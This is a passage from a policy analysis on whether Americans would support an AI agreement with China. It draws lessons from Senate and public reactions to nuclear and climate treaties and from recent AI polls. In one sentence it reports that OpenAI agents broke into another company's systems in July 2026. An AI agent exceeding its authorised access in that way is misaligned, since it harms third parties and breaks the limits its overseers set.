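Nuclear limits also had little effect on ordinary people's daily lives. In 1957, 60 percent of Americans thought testing was necessary to develop nuclear power for peaceful purposes, but nobody had to give up anything they already used. By contrast, people use AI at work and at home, and a pause could delay products they want or hurt companies they have invested in. The 57 percent support for an immediate nuclear freeze is therefore a poor guide to how many people would keep supporting an AI pause once it began to affect them. However, people who use AI every day may follow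 a vote on it more closely than Americans followed the test ban vote in 1999, in which case senators could not count on half the public missing the news.

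## The record of climate negotiations

Limits on emissions, like limits on AI, fall mainly on private companies and their customers, so climate change is closer to AI in this respect than nuclear weapons are. The United States and China have also bargained over this shared risk for decades while competing economically. Most polls since the 1990s have shown Americans in favor of climate agreements, yet the United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, the first agreement with binding limits, and has left its successor, the Paris Agreement, twice.

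### Kyoto and the Senate's conditions

In 1995 the members of the UN climate convention, including the United States, agreed to negotiate stricter commitments for industrialized countries and to exempt developing countries, including China, from any new ones. In July 1997, before the negotiations had finished, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The resolution was named after a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia and a Republican from Nebraska, and it had 65 sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) stated that the United States should not sign an agreement that limited its emissions unless developing countries accepted scheduled limits in the same period, or one that would seriously harm the American economy. Later that year, one senator cited the vote in a speech in the Congressional Record and attacked a treaty that left out more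 than 130 developing nations, including China and India.

China could have met the first condition by accepting a limit on its emissions. The second condition set no threshold for serious harm, so a senator from a coal state could keep claiming such harm whatever China did.

The resolution had no legal force, but Bill Clinton took it seriously. In October 1997 he pledged to accept no binding obligations unless key developing nations "meaningfully participate", words the Wisconsin Legislature later quoted in a resolution. Senate staff attended the Kyoto talks as observers and got the clause on ratifying later targets tightened, according to the Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads*. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 still set limits only for industrialized countries. Clinton signed it in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate,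 and George W. Bush rejected it, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* recounts. In Putnam's terms, the win-sets did not overlap, because developing countries had entered the talks on the promise of an exemption and the Senate would not accept a treaty that exempted China.

Voters seem to have been more flexible than senators. Pew Research Center's *Americans Support Action on Global Warming* (1997) reports that, on the eve of Kyoto, most Americans were willing to join other countries in setting environmental standards and even to pay more for gasoline. In the same poll, 70 percent thought rich and poor countries should share the effort equally, and only 19 percent would have let poorer ones do less. But India Environment Portal's *US public says yes to Kyoto Protocol* (1998) describes a University of Maryland survey in which a majority favored ratifying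 the treaty even if developing countries made no cuts. These results are compatible, since people can prefer equal terms and still think an unequal treaty better than none, but the Senate had made that preference a condition for ratification.

Few Americans held firm views on joining the Kyoto Protocol. After Bush rejected it, an ABC News poll that summarized the arguments on both sides found 61 percent for joining and 26 percent against. When Gallup later asked about the decision to stay out, 20 percent approved, 21 percent disapproved and the other 59 percent were unsure, so Bush had little to fear from public opinion.

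### What happened when China made a commitment

On November 12, 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced climate targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China agreed for the first time to a peak in its carbon dioxide emissions, by around 2030, and would get about 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET*, the energy target would require China to add 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of zero-emission capacity, close to the total US generating capacity at the time. Obama's advisers had chosen a US target that they thought achievable under existing law, without action by Congress.

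The announcement was a good test of the argument that China will not do its part. Mitch McConnell, about to become Senate majority leader, had just won reelection in Kentucky, a coal state, after telling voters that the United States would be foolish to limit its growth by cutting pollution if countries like China did not do the same. After the announcement he complained that the deal required the Chinese "to do nothing at all for 16 years" (*McConnell ‘distressed’ at U.S.-China climate pact, signaling fight*, Los Angeles Times, 2014). James Inhofe, another leading Republican, called it a "nonbinding charade". Both men had sponsored the 1997 resolution. Barbara Boxer, a Democratic senator, said Congress no longer had an excuse for inaction.

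McConnell's description was wrong, and Jacobson (2014) rated it "Mostly False" in *Mitch McConnell says U.S.-China climate deal means China won't have to do*. China could not meet a 2030 target by starting in 2030, and it had to double the non-fossil share of its energy from about 10 percent, as The Conversation's *Does the new climate deal let China do nothing for 16 years?* (2014) pointed out. But the Republicans had grounds to object, because the 1997 resolution demanded commitments in the same period, and China's target came five years after the American one and let emissions rise in the meantime. China had also begun expanding renewable energy before the deal, which made its promise more believable but also suggests that Obama obtained little that China would not have done anyway.

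McConnell also complained that Obama's regulations were "creating havoc" in his state, and an earlier Chinese target would not have changed that. The deal gave Democrats a good answer to the claim that China was doing nothing, but it did not win over the leading opponents, who objected instead to its timing and lack of legal force. Donald Trump was still objecting to the timing in June 2017, when he complained that the Paris Agreement let China increase its emissions for another 13 years. In January 2026 the White House justified leaving a long list of international bodies partly on the ground that they promoted "radical climate policies", an objection that no Chinese promise could answer.

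### How negotiators kept Paris away from the Senate

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. It must submit the target, update it every five years and report on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet it. The European Union wanted to oblige countries at least to "implement" their targets, and the United States refused. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, explains that American negotiators wanted only obligations the president could accept alone. These were procedural, repeated what the Senate had approved in 1992, or matched existing American law. Werksman, a lawyer who took part in climate negotiations for various governments from 1991, also describes the agreement as shaped to accommodate American domestic politics. China and India had rejected binding targets too, so the Senate was not the only reason the targets are not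 binding.

One word nearly kept the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. In October 2015 the State Department assured Bob Corker, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that it was not seeking binding emissions targets. But the final draft in December said that developed countries "shall" cut emissions across their whole economies, where earlier drafts had said "should". Lederman (2015), in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, explains that "shall" would have created a legal obligation, which American officials apparently thought would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate or majorities in both chambers. John Kerry, the secretary of state, said the United States would not join unless the word was changed. The French hosts warned that reopening the text could unravel the whole deal.

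*How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* (Friedman, 2015) describes Kerry and China's chief negotiator, Xie Zhenhua, conferring near the stage shortly before the final session. A clerk then read out the change in a list of typographical errors. A Malaysian negotiator who had wanted to keep "shall" complained afterwards that "the U.S. gets what it wants".

This partly supports Schelling's idea that a constraint at home strengthens a negotiator abroad. Other governments believed that Kerry could not accept "shall", and they gave way. But they were helping him avoid the Senate rather than win its approval, and he obtained a weaker American obligation. A hostile Senate may likewise do more to help American negotiators reduce their own promises on AI than to help them get larger ones from China.

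Avoiding a Senate vote on the Paris Agreement also let opponents question its legitimacy. In an August 2025 survey of voters by Napolitan News (2025), 43 percent said the United States should not have to follow agreements like Paris that the Senate had not ratified, and 37 percent said it should.

### Two exits, and talks in between

Trump announced the first US exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but it did not take effect until November 2020. The agreement barred countries from giving notice until three years after it came into force, and then required them to wait another year. The United States rejoined within months under Joe Biden. Only the one-year wait applied to the second exit. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records that the United States gave notice on January 27, 2025. The withdrawal took effect a year later.

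The Paris Agreement's waiting periods for withdrawal kept the United States in the agreement for most of Trump's first term, but they did not make him carry out Obama's climate policy. In 2025, while the United States was still a member of the climate convention, his administration also failed to submit a required report on American emissions, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*.

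Between the two US exits from the Paris Agreement, Biden's officials negotiated with China again. Beijing suspended climate talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. In November 2023, after Kerry and Xie met at the Sunnylands estate in California, the two governments issued a joint statement in which they agreed to start a working group, support a global effort to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030, and make their next targets cover all greenhouse gases instead of carbon dioxide alone. The statement was only a political commitment. Public opinion about the climate in either country seems to have had little to do with the suspension or the restart.

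China kept its promise about its next climate target after Trump had abandoned American climate diplomacy. In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035. Many climate analysts thought the target too modest, but the announcement shows that Chinese pledges did not depend on American ones.

The latest American exit goes further than the first two. On February 27, 2026, the United States gave notice that it was leaving the climate convention itself, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives the effective date as February 27, 2027. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris*, which supports the exit, treats it as a way to stop a future president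 from simply rejoining. Lawyers writing for Just Security think the Senate's 1992 approval still stands, in which case a new president could rejoin the convention within 90 days and Paris 30 days later.

In November 2026 the US government stayed away from the UN climate conference for the second year in a row. Democratic lawmakers and governors, whose party had just won the congressional elections, went anyway and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Foreign governments have heard an American promise to return before. Observers quoted in Eco-Business' *Democratic midterm wins may boost COP31 hopes* expected the elections to have little immediate effect, since Trump still controls the relevant policy.

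### Why majority support did not protect the agreement

Support for belonging to Paris has hardly moved. It was 71 percent in 2016 and 68 percent in 2023, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements*. In November 2025 Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Change in the American Mind*, found it at 77 percent among registered voters. Their results by party help explain why Trump could ignore it:

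| Registered voters | Want the US in Paris | Oppose Trump's decision to leave | Call global warming "very important" to their 2026 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 97% | 96% | 65% |
| Moderate and conservative Democrats | 89% | 82% | 56% |
| Liberal and moderate Republicans | 79% | 53% | 15% |
| Conservative Republicans | 47% | 25% | 4% |
| All | 77% | 64% | 35% |

Among liberal and moderate Republicans, opposition to leaving the Paris Agreement was 26 points lower than support for belonging to it, and among conservative Republicans it was 22 points lower. Some people who like the agreement evidently do not object when Trump leaves it. Many followed their leader when he abandoned a commitment, whereas the theory of audience costs implies that voters would punish him. The share of Republicans who wanted to take part in the agreement fell from 56 percent in 2016 to 36 percent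 in 2017, the year Trump announced the first exit, and recovered to 50 percent by late 2024. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs thinks messages from Republican leaders partly explain the gap between the parties.

Even voters who opposed the exit mostly had other priorities. Global warming came 24th of 25 issues when people rated how important each would be to their vote, and only 1 percent chose it as their most important issue. In April 2026, 59 percent said a candidate's position on fossil fuels would not decide their vote (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, *Climate Change in the American Mind*, 2026). *What do Americans think about the environment?* (Dennehy, 2014) describes the same pattern in a 2014 poll, in which Americans supported taking part in climate treaty talks by two to one but gave environmental problems a low priority. Democrats care much more about the issue, but a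 Republican president does not need their votes.

Coal miners, mine owners and the towns that depend on them expected to lose from limits on emissions and cared intensely about climate policy. They lived in states with two senators each. McConnell built a campaign around their fears, and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, also opposed some of Obama's energy policies. The benefits of a stable climate are far larger in total than these losses, but spread across the world and over many decades. Many supporters of climate policy also become less sure when pollsters mention costs. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Despite Trump Withdrawal, Americans Back Paris Climate Agreement*, only 43 percent of Americans, and 13 percent of Republicans, wanted immediate action on climate change even if it involved significant costs.

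### Did smog change China's policy?

The timing of China's turn towards climate commitments suggests that public opinion may have moved an authoritarian government. In January 2013 extreme smog in Beijing set off complaints online. The government issued a national clean-air plan that September, the premier declared war on pollution the following March, and Xi made his climate pledge with Obama eight months later. The White House listed China's plans to address air pollution among its reasons for expecting Chinese emissions to peak early, though it had an interest in persuading Americans that China's target was realistic.

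The sequence fits the claim, but cleaner air does not require lower carbon emissions. Filters on power stations remove soot and sulfur but not carbon dioxide, and moving a coal plant away from Beijing improves the city's air without reducing emissions. If smog had been the main motive, the government could also have eased off as the air improved, but Chinese companies built solar and wind power faster than ever. Sadasivam (2025) describes China as leading the world's race to build renewables while the United States stood aside.

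Industrial policy explains that persistence better. Chinese leaders had supported makers of solar panels, batteries and electric cars since before the smog peaked, and by the 2020s these companies dominated world markets. Energy security explains why China kept building coal plants at the same time, which neither smog nor climate policy can explain. China imports most of its oil, which an enemy could cut off at sea, but it mines most of its own coal and makes its own solar panels.

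Public anger probably affected how soon officials acted and where, especially on coal burning near the big eastern cities. The leadership responded to a grievance that people could see and breathe, in ways that also served its economic plans. But officials kept control of the issue. When the journalist Chai Jing released a documentary about smog in 2015, it drew well over 100 million views within days, and censors then removed it.

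### What carries over to AI

The argument that China will not do its part is stronger for AI than it was for climate change. An American cut in emissions reduces warming a little whatever China does, but an American limit on AI training might do little for safety if Chinese developers carried on, and the United States could lose its lead. Some people who make the argument about AI would therefore probably change their minds if China accepted a limit that outsiders could check. But the leading opponents of climate agreements found new objections after 2014, and American companies that expect to lose money from an AI limit would have the same incentive to find them.

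China's climate record is weak evidence that it would accept limits on AI. Its climate pledges helped industries that the Party wanted to build, whereas a cap on computing power would hold back the AI industry. Safety testing that keeps AI systems under the government's control is more like the climate pledges, because the leadership has its own reasons to want it. China may keep such promises, as it did with its 2035 climate target, but they would not require it to give up much.

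The Paris method could work for shared AI safety tests. Each government would set its own standards and legally have to publish and update them, though the five-year cycle used in Paris would be far too slow. The method suits strict limits less well. Obama could promise emissions cuts because Congress had already passed laws that let him regulate pollution, but a cap on AI training would probably need a new law. Paris also survived the American exits because nearly 200 other countries stayed in, whereas an agreement between only the United States and China would end if either left.

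Paris suffered because Republican leaders treated it as a Democratic president's project. An AI agreement signed by a Republican president might avoid that problem, provided that Democrats did not turn against it for the same reason. Negotiators could also copy the Paris agreement's waiting period before a country can withdraw. But AI developers can release several generations of models in a year, so American hawks would object to a wait as long as the one in Paris if they suspected China of cheating. A much shorter wait would give Beijing little protection against a new American president who wanted to withdraw.

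## Polls of Americans on AI, China and international limits

Large majorities of Americans think AI is dangerous and moving too fast. They are less united about slowing down if China might then take the lead, and pollsters have rarely asked them about an agreement with China. The Paris Agreement showed that years of majority support may not protect an agreement, so it also matters how strongly people hold their views and how much their answers change with the wording of the question.

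### Risk and pace

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 percent found it too slow. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans differed little on this, but they disagreed more about how important it was to compete with other countries.

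A national Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had similar results. It found that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. Eighty-six percent favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed.

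More Americans want AI to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac asked what US AI companies should do, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, reports the same preference. A joint pause would therefore go further than most Americans want, while an incident channel or shared safety tests would barely slow AI.

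Quinnipiac asked about American companies, not about a limit that China would share. In the 1950s, most Americans supported stopping nuclear tests only if Moscow stopped too. Most already say that American companies should slow down on AI, so a president would not need Chinese participation to make a slowdown popular. This fits the indifference to international rules that Lundgren and Tallberg found, but it also means that large majorities for slowing down are poor evidence of support for a deal with Beijing.

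Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. When asked to choose between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards. A president might therefore win public support for a joint pause if Congress had passed no AI rules, but opponents could take away much of that support by proposing domestic safety standards.

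Some of the largest majorities probably arise partly because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they controlled it. In a study by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The Institute's statement was also easier to accept because it would let companies go ahead once they had shown control.

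Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents harming it. An agreement to keep AI from helping terrorists make pathogens might therefore be easier to explain to voters than one to prevent losing control of a model, even if both required the same tests.

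### Staying ahead of China

Two well-known surveys seem to conflict on how much Americans want to lead in AI. In spring 2025, RAND, a policy and national security research institute, asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent gave it at least a 6 and 37 percent a 10. RAND concluded that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win. But in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, only 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important.

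Pew's headline figure excludes the 34 percent of respondents who called leadership somewhat important. Including them brings the total to 77 percent, close to RAND's 72 percent, which counts everyone above the middle of its scale. Most Americans probably want their country to lead, but fewer than half feel strongly about it.

Neither survey asked what people would give up to lead, but other pollsters have asked this directly. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a survey by Change Research, the polling firm where he works. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarizes a Politico poll. A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative advocacy project, tested how far the threat of Chinese leadership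 would reduce support for limits.

| Poll | Choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 12 to 15, 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 percent careful, 20 percent rapid |
| Change Research, April 3 to 7, 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | A majority for stricter rules |
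| America's New Majority Project, 2024 | Limits on AI or the fastest possible development, after considering the threat of China leading | 50 percent for limits, 33 percent for speed |
| Politico, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |

The Fox News question made caution easy to choose because it left out the possibility that a careful country would fall behind. Change Research's question included that possibility, and a majority still wanted stricter rules, with more Republicans for them than against. Politico's respondents split, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. One likely reason is that people can imagine the United States staying ahead under strict rules, but not when the question is about slowing down and falling behind. The polls also used different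 samples and took place months apart, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

The 2024 poll gives a rough idea of how much the argument about China can change opinion. At first, 66 percent of respondents preferred limits and 19 percent preferred rapid development. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for limits fell by 16 points and support for rapid development rose by 14, which left limits ahead by 17 points. Some respondents may have guessed which answer the sponsor wanted the second time.

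Polls for groups that want AI regulation have found less concern about the race with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers who want protection from AI. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute shared a poll with TIME in which a large majority of voters doubted that the United States should race China without rules. These sponsors have an interest in the results, but polls by Fox News and Change Research found much the same.

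Americans who choose safety over speed may still care about China. In a Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, a majority wanted stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. A majority also wanted to keep the American lead and to slow China's AI development. A limit on both countries could give people with these views much of what they want, since it would slow China as well as American companies. A president could make that case for an agreement, as long as people believed China would comply.

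Older Americans' response to an AI agreement with China would be hard to predict. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, against 26 percent of those under 30. But older voters were also the most worried about AI in the AI Policy Institute survey, where 73 percent of those 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Older people vote at high rates, so a debate over an agreement could depend a good deal on whether they were thinking more about the risks of AI or the rivalry with China.

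In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. This 20-point gap is much larger than those on most safety measures. In the AI Policy Institute survey, for example, Republicans and Democrats differed by only 5 points on mandatory standards and by 1 point on waiting to build smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it. Republican politicians who want to oppose an agreement would therefore probably do better to call it a gift to China than to say AI is safe.

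Americans disagree about whether China or the United States is ahead in AI. In June 2026, according to Pew Research Center, 36 percent thought China was more advanced, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent called them equal and 33 percent were not sure. But *People around the world see a winner on AI*, a story from the same month, describes a survey by the research firm Public First in which just over half of Americans saw the United States as the dominant AI power. Pew let people say they were unsure, but this cannot fully explain the difference, because respondents who picked one country chose China three to one. Many people may understand "more advanced" and "dominant power" differently, or may never have thought about either.

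If people reason about AI as they did in the Arctic experiments, the third who think China leads might believe a cap on computing power would make the American disadvantage permanent. A president who wanted a deal would have reason to tell them the United States was ahead, while companies seeking lighter regulation would have reason to say China was catching up.

### Treaties and trust

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveyed 3,242 adults in September 2023 and found that 70 percent wanted the United States to join a treaty limiting the development of AI and its military uses. Support was 78 percent among Democrats and 67 percent among Republicans. In the same survey, only 45 percent of Republicans supported taking part in the Paris Agreement, so AI had not yet divided the parties as climate change had.

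The figure is old, and respondents had little reason to think about such a treaty, since no government was proposing one. They may have been expressing that they like agreements in general. In the same survey, about as many people wanted to be in the Paris Agreement, 74 percent wanted to join the International Criminal Court, 66 percent favored a Pacific trade agreement and 63 percent favored the nuclear deal with Iran. The United States now belongs to none of these. Public support of around 70 percent for a treaty is evidently common, and it has not been enough to get the country into these agreements or keep it in them.

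The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation offers a better test, because it gives people a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides before asking for their decision. It surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in online panels between July 30 and August 7, 2025. In *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the program reports that 74 percent wanted the United States to work towards a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons, which fire on targets without human control, and create an international agency to enforce the ban.

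Between 60 and 64 percent of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the warning that enemies who used such weapons could gain an advantage. Many of them must have supported the treaty anyway. Support differed little between the parties and was 71 percent even in the most Republican states. This makes the result more robust than most, although support had fallen from 81 percent in 2024. The survey also described a worldwide treaty rather than an agreement with China, and its arguments were calm and balanced, unlike those in a television advertising campaign.

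Support was lower when the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with allies on AI standards, with 55 percent in favor and 26 percent against. This was one of the least popular measures in the survey. People may see more point in a treaty that restrains rivals than in shared standards among allies. They may also dislike other countries influencing American rules.

The biggest doubt about China is whether it would keep its word. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. The sponsor had a stake in that answer, and naming the Communist Party instead of China probably increased distrust. But people would probably still express a good deal of distrust if asked a neutral question.

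A rough calculation shows how much trust could matter. Suppose the 74 percent who expect cheating treat a joint limit as if only the United States were slowing down, and support it at the 50 percent rate found in the whole sample after thinking about Chinese leadership. Suppose the rest support it at the sample's initial rate of 66 percent. Total support would be 0.74 × 50 + 0.26 × 66, or about 54 percent. If dislike of dealing with Beijing then lowered support by 5 points, it would fall to about 49 percent, short of a majority. If good inspections halved the number who expect cheating, support before that loss would rise to about 60 percent.

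The real figures could be quite different, partly because people who distrust China are probably more hawkish to begin with. The test ban gives some reason for hope, since most Americans favored it even though they doubted that Moscow would comply. People may support an agreement because they expect inspectors to catch cheating, or because they think a flawed limit is better than none.

### Cooperation with China, in general and in particular

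Americans have become friendlier towards China while the two governments have been talking. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that people surveyed by the Chicago Council in July 2026 rated China 39 on average, up from 26 in 2024, on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). In the same survey, 57 percent favored friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40 percent wanted to limit the growth of its power. Responsible Statecraft, an outlet that argues for a less confrontational foreign policy, cites a Hart poll for the Searchlight Institute with a similar split, 50 percent to 40.

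Most Americans still don't see China as a friend. After Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in November 2026, YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) found that 28 percent called China an enemy, 32 percent called it unfriendly, and only 21 percent called it friendly or an ally. Many people evidently want to cooperate with a country they dislike. Montanaro's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) similarly reports that in a May 2026 poll for NPR and the Chicago Council, most Americans saw China as an economic rival seeking dominance but also wanted to keep trading with it.

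Trump's strongest supporters are the main exception. Kafura found that 63 percent of Republicans who identify with the MAGA movement wanted to limit China's power, while 57 percent of other Republicans preferred cooperation. MAGA supporters made up 61 percent of Republicans. Trump had been seeking better relations with Xi since at least May, so his most loyal voters had not simply adopted his policy. But Republicans overall felt warmer towards China than in 2024, and they might follow Trump further if he asked them to support a particular agreement.

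No pollster appears to have asked Americans about a specific AI agreement between the United States and China. The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,623 citizens from November 20 to 23 came close, with questions about an agreement with Russia and China to reduce nuclear weapons and, separately, about the pace and regulation of AI. Questions about trade and technology are the nearest substitute.

The Reagan Institute, which favors a strong American military and a firm line on China, surveyed 1,254 adults between May 26 and June 3, 2026, for its *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026). It asked roughly half of them about a deal in which the United States would ease restrictions on selling China advanced technology with possible military uses. In return, China would provide rare earth minerals and buy more American farm products. Forty-eight percent supported the deal and 44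 percent opposed it, a gap too small to mean much in a sample that size. But 24 percent were strongly opposed and only 15 percent strongly in favor, so opponents might be easier to mobilize.

Americans are far more supportive when polls ask about economic cooperation in general. A May 2026 poll of 1,000 adults by YouGov for American Compass, which campaigns for tighter chip controls, asked whether Trump should seek a deal to increase economic cooperation with China or take a hard line that would separate the two economies. Respondents preferred a deal by 66 percent to 12, and even those American Compass defined as "China hawks" preferred one by 55 percent to 24. Yet 58 percent of the whole sample wanted a complete ban on selling China advanced AI chips. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* also found the public open to a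 trade deal.

Not everyone who wants better relations with China supports looser chip controls. The AI Policy Institute found that 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI. An agreement that loosened chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments would face this opposition. Leaving the controls in place would avoid it, but China's negotiators might find such an agreement much less attractive.

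A question about Iran suggests how people might react to a negotiated limit with inspections. After American military action there earlier in the year, the Reagan Institute asked people which outcome they would most like to see. Only 39 percent chose the most popular option, a settlement that left the government in place in exchange for verifiable limits on its nuclear and missile programs, while 36 percent wanted a new government. Many people who would accept a limit on a rival would evidently prefer to defeat it, and the equivalent with China would be winning the AI race outright.

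### Whether anyone would vote on it

Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on September 29, before the November midterm elections, found that 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. But someone can prefer such a candidate and still vote for an opponent because of the cost of living. Climate polls found the same kind of preference for years, and few Republicans based their votes on it.

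Neither party has a secure advantage on AI. In that poll, 42 percent of voters thought Democrats would handle it better and 29 percent chose Republicans. Two weeks earlier, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, and 13 percent did. Some of its respondents may have named the party they usually support because the question did not suggest another answer.

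The Annenberg Public Policy Center found further signs that AI is not yet a settled party issue. It asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various policies better than Trump, and 24 percent answered "about the same" on AI regulation, the largest share for any of the policies. Many voters could still accept an AI agreement from either party, but they could also turn against one once their own party's leaders opposed it, as Republicans did with the Paris climate agreement.

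Low ratings for Trump's handling of AI are also hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a November Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 26 percent of registered voters approved. In the September AP-NORC poll, 31 percent of adults did. But Trump's overall approval in Quinnipiac's September poll was 34 percent, so many people may have been judging the president rather than his AI policy. An agreement with China might not improve his ratings among people who already disliked him, even if they wanted that agreement.

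Events have not made Americans steadily more alarmed about AI. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) found that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By September the figure was 53 percent, which Quinnipiac called little changed, even though OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems in July. The incident may have made little impression, but a question about daily life is a poor measure of fear of a catastrophe, and people can come to care more about an issue without changing their minds about it.

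Local votes on data centers show that some people will act on their dislike of the industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 such measures in 10 states on November 3, and voters sided against data centers in almost all of them. However, Capital B reports that opponents mostly complained about water use, air pollution and utility bills, and an agreement with China would not lower their electricity bills.

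The two causes overlap somewhat. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 57 percent preferred banning local data centers to having them with no AI rules, but only 38 percent preferred a ban when the alternative included AI safety requirements and job protections. Some of the anger about data centers therefore seems to be about uncontrolled AI. Politicians who saw voters reject these projects may become more willing to restrict AI companies, but domestic restrictions would satisfy most of these voters without any talks with Beijing.

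### How much room the public leaves a president

The public would probably let a president sign the milder agreements. Nothing in the polls suggests that many people would object to an incident channel, and most would hardly notice one. The best evidence of public support is for a promise to keep humans in control of weapons, since people still supported a much stronger treaty after hearing the arguments against it. Support in the most Republican states matters especially for the Senate, because their senators could vote for such a treaty without defying most constituents.

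Shared safety tests should also be acceptable to the public if the president can show that they do not give China valuable technology. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans wanted to keep AI from American adversaries. An opponent could cite that result against even a modest exchange of testing methods.

Verified limits on computing power are near the most the public would accept. Support might be anywhere from below half to about 70 percent, depending on whether people thought mainly about AI's dangers, falling behind or Chinese cheating. Support for a joint pause is just as uncertain, and most people would rather slow AI than stop it and prefer safety standards to a ban. The public seems even less likely to accept trading advanced chips for Chinese promises, because about as many people oppose such exchanges as support them, and the opponents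 feel more strongly.

These majorities are not firm enough to force a reluctant president to negotiate. Voters can get much of what they want from domestic regulation, and neither party has yet had reason to make an AI agreement with China a test of loyalty. A Republican president would also have to worry about MAGA supporters who want to limit China's power, since they can punish Republican legislators in primaries. But the polls give little support to a president who says the public would never accept a deal. Most Americans want to cooperate with China and slow AI down, and nobody has yet tried to persuade them that one agreement could do both.

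## Evidence on Chinese public opinion

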